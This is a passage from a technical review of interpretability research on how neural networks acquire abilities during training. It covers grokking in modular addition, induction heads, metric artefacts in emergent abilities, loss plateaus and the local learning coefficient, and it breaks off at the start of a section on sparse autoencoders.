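The best-understood small models add numbers modulo a prime P. They became popular because Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a puzzling result in *Grokking*: networks trained on small artificial datasets sometimes went from chance to perfect accuracy on new problems long after they had fitted their training examples. They called this delayed generalisation grokking, and found that it took more training when the dataset was smaller.

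In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

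The trained network adds numbers by adding angles:

1. The embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and the whole number k is called the frequency. It stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two positions using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
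3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is a weighted sum of the results of step 2.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

For example, 5 + 4 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7. At k = 1, the number 5 sits at about 257° and 4 at about 206°. Together they make 463°, which is the same position as 103°, where 2 sits. The table gives the score cos(2πk(5+4−c)/7) of every possible answer:

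| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Every frequency scores c = 2 highest, but each has different second-best answers, so adding the frequencies together widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. This matters more for larger moduli. With P = 113, a single frequency gives the best wrong answer 99.8% of the right answer's score. The network used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five from the network's output, the error rose sharply. When they removed everything else, the error fell by 70%.

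### The mechanism forms before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track it earlier in training. They measured the network's error when they kept only the five key frequencies in its output (the "restricted loss") and its error on the training problems when they removed those frequencies (the "excluded loss").

Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorised its training problems, and the key frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, because the network was gradually coming to depend on the trigonometric method. The test loss dropped only after that, as weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. The jump in accuracy therefore came from removing a competing solution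 after the new mechanism had formed.

These measures rely on the five frequencies, which are known only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come.

Later research has shown that the delay alone is poor evidence of new representations. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which only reweights its inputs. On the Collatz task, grokking appeared only when the training set contained too few different numbers (in base 8, fewer than roughly four to eight thousand). *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) removed the delay from modular addition by restricting the architecture to match the task's symmetries.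 Evidence for a new representation therefore has to come from what the network computes after training that it could not compute before.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in an image-generating model that received the numbers as pictures and drew the answer, so the method is not specific to transformers that read symbols. Its details can vary, however. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which different architectures and training settings led to different circuits.

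### Whether the frequencies are new

Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and 56 waves, one for each frequency. Random initial weights therefore contain every frequency weakly, and training might do no more than amplify a few of them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed this process in a network with 512 hidden units that added modulo 23, where there are 11 frequencies. Each unit started with a mixture of all 11 and ended with one, and together the units covered all 11. When the initial weights are small, the frequencies within a unit grow independently of one another. A frequency has an advantage if it starts out large and if its waves in the unit's input and output weights are already nearly aligned, meaning that the output wave's phase is about twice the input wave's. A badly aligned frequency has to shift its phase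 before it can grow quickly. He, Wang and colleagues proved this for units that square their input and observed the same final pattern in ordinary ReLU units.

The random initial weights largely determine which frequency each unit ends up using, so this part of learning is selection among frequencies already present. But the presence of a frequency in random weights means very little, because an arbitrary list of numbers, such as a column of telephone numbers, contains the same waves.

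The position of a single number on a circle is not a new variable in Nanda's network either. The network's 113 starting vectors have 128 dimensions, so a weighted sum of each vector's entries can almost certainly recover any property of the number it represents, including cos(wa). The position of the sum, cos(w(a+b)), is different because computing it requires multiplying properties of a by properties of b. In Zhong and Andreas's experiment with random transformers, training only the unembedding left accuracy on new sums at chance, which suggests that the sum's position isn't readable in such a network at the start. That position is therefore a new explicit variable, although the frequencies the network uses to encode it come from the random start. Training adds no expressive power, because the architecture is fixed.

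The evidence for a new composition is weaker. No single unit in He and colleagues' network can add, because the score it gives each answer includes error terms that depend on the unit's phase. Units that share a frequency have evenly spread phases, so most of these errors cancel. He and colleagues derived what remains for units that square their input and cover all frequencies evenly. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer, 2, scores 2.5, up to a common factor. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.75 because they equal 4 + 4 and 5 + 5 modulo 7, and all others score −1. The network therefore needs many units to get the right answer, but these units took shape at the same time, so training didn't join steps that had been working separately.

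Researchers still differ on when the structure appears. Nanda and colleagues found that their network did not use the key frequencies during memorisation. He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the sums and found the frequencies already growing at that stage. These frequencies produced a noisy version of the trigonometric solution that fitted only the training data, and weight decay then pruned the weaker ones from each unit. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also gives weight decay a central role, as a threshold that determines whether the wave structure forms at all.

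### Induction heads

Induction heads connect these small models to real language models. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text and "Mrs" appears again, a language model can use two attention heads in different layers to predict "Dursley". A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before. The induction head, in the later layer, attends from the new "Mrs" to the position with that record and raises the probability of "Dursley". (Real tokens are often shorter than words.) The same circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

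*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured how well each model used context by how much lower its error was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads appeared during the same period. The models also began to make a new kind of mistake. They became worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because earlier in the passage "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley".

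One-layer models showed no such change. An induction head needs to search for tokens by what came before them, and a standard one-layer transformer has no earlier layer to supply that information. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture slightly so that each head could mix a token's key (the vector a head uses to search for it) with the key of the token before it. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Here the new expressive power came from the change to the architecture, not from training.

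When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost almost all of the benefit they had gained from context. For their largest models, they had only correlational evidence, based on about 15 checkpoints per model.

### Which part of the circuit causes the jump

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for the cause of the sudden change by intervening during training. Their two-layer transformer saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third character of the same kind as one of them. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to look them up in the context. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the context and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

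The researchers "clamped" parts of the circuit by holding chosen activations throughout training at the values they would have if those parts already worked, so the model had to learn only the rest. They identified three interacting parts: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the current character with the earlier one, and copying the right label to the output.

| What the researchers supplied | How the model learned the rest |
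|---|---|
| Nothing | A long plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token only | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | A sharper jump, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and matching | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| Previous-token step and copying | Almost smoothly |

The jump comes from the interaction between the parts. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, as each of the two layers of weights does in a deep linear network. In a simplified version of Singh and colleagues' model, the strengths of the three parts are a, b and c, the output is abc, and the correct output is 1. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.01, this rate is about 0.0001. Clamping b and c at 1 raises it to 0.99, and a rises smoothly from the first step.

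The three parts also respond to different features of the data. More kinds of character delayed the matching, and more labels delayed the copying. Both changes delayed the jump, but a graph of the model's loss would not have shown why.

An induction circuit is a better candidate for a new composition than modular addition, because it has distinct steps that different heads can reuse. It also contains a new explicit variable, a record of the previous token in a form that the later head can search. However, the clamping experiment shows only that each step is easy to learn once the others are in place, not that the steps already worked in an unclamped model before training joined them.

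Singh and colleagues also found that ablating (removing) heads one at a time can make a head look unused when the model does use it. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, and removing any one of them barely affected accuracy because the others compensated. Removing all but one was much more informative.

More recent studies support the view that a gradual process underlies the abrupt change. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times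 as long.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contribute most to induction heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. Influential examples from much earlier or later worked just as well when used during the jump. The heads also kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that window, so no special batch of data triggers the change.

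The window that Olsson and colleagues reported also varies between models. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in two models trained on the DCLM dataset, and after about 6 billion in a model trained on the Pile. All three models had roughly one billion parameters. The study also includes a warning against treating every change in attention as the same event, because heads in the DCLM models came to attend heavily to the first token only after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as the induction circuit needed.

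### What changes while the loss is flat

In grokking, a network trains on a fixed set of examples that it can memorise. Plateaus also occur when every training example is new, and in these cases too the network changes internally before its loss falls.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and write out the first, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The model quickly learned to copy the first number, then made little progress for a while. During this plateau, the share of its attention on the correct positions was already rising.

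To test whether attention was holding the model back, the researchers scaled the attention at the correct positions during training. Multiplying it by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they gave a new model the final attention weights and embeddings and trained the rest from scratch, there was no marked plateau. Supplying the final feed-forward layer instead did not help. The model slowly acquired access to the right inputs, which made the quantities it needed newly available to later layers.

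Early training can also remove distinctions that a random network has. In Gopalani and Hu's model, the internal vectors for different output positions became nearly parallel within about 50 steps, and the model repeated the same token. The same thing happened in real language models. In four Pythia models, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for successive generated tokens (1 means they point the same way) rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 at the start to more than 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. A researcher who used a checkpoint with nearly parallel vectors as the baseline would mistake some distinctions that the random network already had for new ones.

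Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, proved that a network's features can improve a great deal while the loss barely moves. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on a target that depends on only a few directions in the input. If the initial weights are tiny, they can turn towards the right directions while remaining too small to affect the output much. Kumar measured how closely the directions the network is sensitive to match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and showed that the match improves by at least half during this plateau, before the loss falls later in the same run.

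An experiment outside the theorem's assumptions showed the same pattern. The target depended on two input coordinates, and the table gives averages over 50 random starts. The refit error is the error of a new output layer fitted to the current hidden units, so it works much like a probe:

| | Start | After 200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the correct directions | 0.028 | 0.986 |
| Refit error | 0.829 | 0.455 |
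| The network's own loss | about 1 | about 1 |

As at the middle checkpoint in the XOR example, the network has gained an explicit variable that a later layer could read, although the variable barely improves the network's own output yet. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and exact gradients, and it doesn't realistically estimate how much data or training a practical network would need.

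*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) found similar progress with polar updates, which resemble those of the Muon optimizer. Features improved over thousands of steps on a plateau, sometimes while the loss rose. By freezing later layers, the researchers could also control the timing of the drop in loss separately from the timing of feature learning.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit

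Researchers can learn what a model's features support by training an output layer, or by changing the model's input or internal activations without further training. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, using small diffusion models, which generate images from a description. They trained the models on images of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training images.

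At first, the models responded to the new description by drawing something close to one of the familiar kinds of circle. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs began drawing small blue circles after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. The researchers also tested the same checkpoints in two other ways. They added or subtracted the component for a concept such as "blue" inside the model, or they exaggerated the colour in the description, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000, but not earlier.

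Editing the activations might itself have supplied the missing ability, but the exaggerated description is less open to this objection because it goes in through the normal input. In the runs that eventually succeeded with ordinary prompts, Park and colleagues also inserted the part of the finished model that processes descriptions into earlier checkpoints. These could then draw the right image from about the same point in training at which the other two methods began to work. The later stage of training seems mainly to have connected ordinary descriptions to an ability the model already had.

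The change at step 6,000 is probably a new composition, since the models already drew blue circles and small circles and could now combine the two properties. It might also involve new explicit variables, because a model that had stored "large blue circle" as a single pattern would first have to represent colour and size separately. The change at step 8,000 requires neither and only makes the existing ability easier to elicit.

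Park and colleagues found a more extreme case with photographs of faces. In two million training steps, the models never learned to generate women with hats from ordinary prompts, but from about step 500,000, changing their internal representations produced such images. The researchers suggest that generative models in general have such hidden abilities, although they tested only image models and simple combinations of properties. They also contrast their result with grokking in modular addition, where internal measures improve gradually before accuracy jumps. In their experiments, even the hidden ability appeared suddenly, at almost the same step in every run.

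## How sudden jumps in ability are measured and what they show

Claims that language models suddenly gain new abilities first came from comparisons of finished models of different sizes. Researchers can also look for jumps during training by comparing checkpoints of one model, whose architecture stays fixed. A small model is not an early stage of a larger one, because it starts from different random weights and often has fewer layers, so a jump between sizes may reflect what the larger architecture can express. Both kinds of jump are seen in test scores, and researchers need further evidence to tell whether anything inside the model changed suddenly.

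### Emergent abilities and model size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose well above it. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower it.

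One example of a sudden jump comes from a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major change to the architecture.

Wei and colleagues had few explanations for these jumps. They suggested that a problem with many sequential steps might need a model with at least that many layers. In that case, the larger model would have more expressive power because of its architecture, regardless of its training. They also suggested that some tasks require a model large enough to store the relevant facts.

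### How a metric can create a jump

Some jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p if the earlier ones are right. An exact-match metric counts only perfect answers, so the expected score is p¹⁰. The last column of the table gives the model's loss on the whole answer, −10 ln p:

| Accuracy per token (p) | Exact match | Loss on the answer |
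|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 5.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Exact match stays near zero while accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.70. It then climbs from 0.11 to 0.60 as accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95. The loss falls steadily throughout.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of effect explains most reported emergence. According to Quanta Magazine, they rescored addition problems with metrics that gave partial credit, and found that the share of correct digits rose gradually with model size. They allowed that some jumps might be genuine.

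Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose accuracy was still close to chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers. They also couldn't use the improving loss to predict the model size at which accuracy would jump.

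*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 monograph on the theory of deep learning, recommends using a continuous score where possible, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the score does.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of test questions, regardless of size or training time. Since loss falls with both, jumps that appear in larger models and jumps that appear during training can be placed on a single scale.

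On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were two collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

To test Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability that the models gave to the correct option, also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It started improving earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without gaining any knowledge, just by becoming less confident. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence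 in a random option has an average score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75.

So the metric alone doesn't explain the jump on exam questions. The loss threshold of 2.2 has no general significance, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. It also doesn't show what changed inside the models. Learning how to answer multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain the jump, because scores on a reading test in much the same format improved from the start. Du and colleagues therefore think the exam questions were harder.

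### Differences between random seeds

Most graphs of ability against size use a single training run for each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained up to 250 models of each size that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In one experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

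As the models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly from low to high, while the share of runs that succeeded rose more gradually. The main exception to this gradual rise was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs first appeared. Three layers therefore seem to be the minimum for this task at the width tested, but only larger models succeeded in most runs. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

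A steady rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump when only one model of each size is trained. Suppose the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and each run either fully succeeds or fully fails. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success. Averaging many runs at each size would give a straight line from 20% to 80%, although no individual model has any of those scores.

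The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They found the same pattern in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies, gave each one new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored close to zero while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all copies reached roughly the guessing score. At 10%, the distribution of loss across copies also had separate peaks for the MMLU questions, but only one peak for the training text.

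Two peaks therefore show that training runs can differ in kind, but the difference may be small. All the Qwen copies started with the same pretrained weights in their other layers, and the two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format.

In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so that "The dog that can bark will sleep" becomes "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" The other moves the first auxiliary and produces "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" On sentences that distinguish the rules, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule, so a score near zero can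 come from a model that has learned a systematic procedure.

Random differences between training runs also affect when a model acquires an ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Models acquired this ability abruptly, at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. If training always stops at the same step, this can also produce a jump in ability with model size, because the larger models have acquired the ability by then and the smaller ones haven't.

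To find what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but forced as many as 16 of its attention heads to attend to the same places as in the later checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement. Some of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and others to the token to be copied, as in an induction circuit.

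The result suggests that the rest of the earlier model could already use the right tokens once attention supplied them. It is some of the best evidence that a jump in a language model came from a new composition of steps that already worked, connected by a new attention pattern. But finding the right token to copy is most of a copying task, so by supplying the attention pattern, the researchers supplied much of the answer. They also had checkpoints only every 1,000 training steps, which is too coarse to show whether the pattern itself formed suddenly.

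They learned more from an artificial task with 16 input bits and 16 output bits. Each output bit depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits was even or odd. The loss of a one-layer transformer fell in a series of jumps, and in each jump the model learned which inputs determined one of the outputs. When the researchers steered attention towards the right inputs from the start, as Gopalani and Hu had done in their experiment, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

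### Attention to grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested whether a jump in ability depends on an earlier internal change by trying to prevent that change. They trained BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might connect "nests" with its adjective, "ugly", and another might connect "builds" with its object, "nests".

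To follow this structure through training, the researchers treated the strongest attention links as guesses about which words belong together, and compared them with a grammatical analysis of newspaper articles. They measured the model's grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model passes if it finds that sentence more probable. To date a jump in either measure f, they looked for the time t at which its slope increased most:

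[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

In all three training runs, the attention structure appeared abruptly while the model's loss was falling steeply. Grammatical ability then jumped before the loss levelled off. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous metrics.

The order of events doesn't prove that the attention structure caused the ability. Chen and colleagues therefore trained more models with an extra term in the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of tests of language understanding, on which the researchers gave each model further training:

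| Attention between related words | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The permanent penalty prevented both jumps, which is good evidence that the jump in grammar depended on the attention structure. But the penalised models kept about 70% of the normal advantage over guessing, which would give a BLiMP score of 0.50. Chen and colleagues accept that the models eventually found other ways to represent some of the grammar. Rewarding the structure also didn't improve grammar. The penalty may have done harm for other reasons too, since a word's grammatical neighbours often help predict it in ways that have little to do with grammar.

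The penalised models had their own early drop in loss, at around 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to an alternative strategy. The two strategies seem to compete. The usual structure appeared sooner and more strongly if the penalty was removed after a brief period. If the penalty lasted well beyond the early drop, the sudden rise in attention structure never happened. The representations a model acquires can therefore depend on what it has already learned, even with the same architecture and text.

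### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss

Chen and colleagues knew which structure to look for. Other changes may go unnoticed because the total loss averages over many examples. In a deep linear network, for example, each mode follows an S-shaped curve, but the sum of many curves with different timings can look smooth.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to take such a sum apart. It has three steps:

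1. At intervals during training, find the directions in the space of weights along which the loss curves most sharply.
2. For each example x and each direction b, work out how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along b. This is roughly (b · ∇L(x; θ_t)) × (b · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)), the slope of the example's loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved. A further term corrects for curvature.
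3. Add up these changes over time, and group the examples whose loss along a given direction follows a similar curve.

If movement in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the example's total loss stays the same, but POLCA records both changes.

The researchers tried this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the digits' positions but didn't separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. In the group with the most carries, 51% of the digits needed one, roughly what one would expect if the grouping ignored carrying. With POLCA, the figure was 97%. More than a third of POLCA's groups had a sudden change after the average loss had flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

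They also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter language model trained on Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they examined, at least one group of tokens fitted a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These results show that a smooth loss curve is weak evidence against sudden learning, but they are less informative about representations. A shared curve suggests that the same movement of the weights helped with all the sums that involve a carry, but the network might not encode the carry as a variable that later layers can read. Probing and ablating the network at checkpoints before and after the change could test this. The 97% figure comes from the best group, and for each direction the researchers excluded the examples whose loss rose along it, about half of the total. They have tested POLCA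 only on small models, because it needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, also looked for changes without choosing an ability in advance. They tracked the local learning coefficient λ, a measure of how tightly the data constrain a model's weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of a minimum. As ε shrinks,

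V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

Two examples with two weights show what λ measures. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. In the network whose output is abx and should be x, every setting with ab = 1 has zero loss. The low-loss settings near any one of these form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. If ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the disc's area shrinks a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. The data determine both weights in the first example but only their product in the second. With d independent weights that all matter, λ is d/2. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that models with a lower λ can be much easier to compress than one would expect from their number of weights.

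Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a language model. Hoogland and colleagues instead took a random walk through weight settings near each checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and measured how much higher the average loss was along the walk than at the checkpoint. A small increase means the loss is nearly flat around the checkpoint and λ is low.

A theorem about Bayesian inference suggests why λ might mark stages of learning. With n training examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest value of roughly

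nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has L = 0.10 and λ = 20. The simple solution wins up to about 9,100 examples, and after that the complex one does. A gradual increase in data thus produces a sudden switch. Language models learn by gradient descent and not by Bayesian inference, so for them this is only an analogy.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They used the points where λ briefly stopped changing to divide training into stages, then looked for other changes in each stage:

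| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous token rose in two first-layer heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to use the wider context |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

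During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal vectors, before the researchers could measure any resulting change in the model's predictions or attention patterns. So the connection between the heads started to form before either head was doing its later job. This doesn't fit the simplest picture of a new composition, in which training joins parts that already work.

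λ doesn't always rise. It fell during the third stage, although the model was acquiring useful structure, and it also fell in the later stages of a second experiment, in which a transformer learned to fit lines to data. Hoogland and colleagues interpret this as the models becoming simpler, which standard theories of learning in stages don't predict.

The match between λ and the other changes is suggestive, but the researchers looked for those changes after drawing the boundaries and didn't test whether one caused the other. As of November 2026, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody had used λ to predict a transition before it happened. Researchers have since estimated λ for language models with up to 9 billion parameters, but *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that these studies had no independently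 identified mechanism to check the estimates against. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where it predicts that strategies progress from simple but poor to complex and better.

### When a jump counts as emergence

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that researchers should use "emergence" as physicists do, for cases where a simpler description of a system becomes possible, rather than for any ability that is surprising or appears suddenly. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from quantities such as its pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. An emergent ability in a language model would similarly require a small set of internal variables that explain what the model does, so that researchers could ignore most of the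 individual weights and activations. The model may develop this internal organisation gradually.

They list five typical signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- A new organisation arises as the system grows.
- A new organisation arises through an abrupt transition.
- The model uses compressed internal representations.
- The model develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
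- What the model learned on one task helps it with others.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time in a small model. This makes a metric artefact less likely, but measures of the output don't identify any internal variables, so the result alone would not meet the standard set by Krakauer and colleagues. They regard the attention structure in BERT as a better candidate. They are more doubtful about the model that represents an Othello board, because one analysis found a large collection of separate rules of thumb where others had found a compact model of the board. The network that adds numbers by adding angles seems to fit their definition well, since a few positions on circles are enough to predict its answers.

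Krakauer and colleagues also argue that claims of emergence are weaker the more a model simply copies structure already present in its training text. This matters less for whether a representation is new, because a variable that reflects the text's structure is still new to a network that didn't encode it before training. A simple description of a finished model's internals shows that something is new only if the same description fails for an earlier checkpoint.

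A computer program may start working only when a programmer adds the last line, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that this sudden improvement doesn't make the result emergent. In the XOR example, too, the answers become correct only after the hidden unit has made XOR readable. A sudden jump in a score therefore doesn't show that a model gained a new representation, and a model can gain one without a jump.

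## Tracking features through the pretraining of language models

Some researchers look for new representations directly by comparing a model's activations at successive checkpoints. They can use probes to track properties that somebody has already labelled, such as grammatical number. To look for features that nobody has named, they fit a large dictionary of directions to the activations and follow its entries through training. Much of this work uses the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints per training run. Each run lasts 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each.

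### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that takes an activation vector a from a language model and rebuilds it in two steps:

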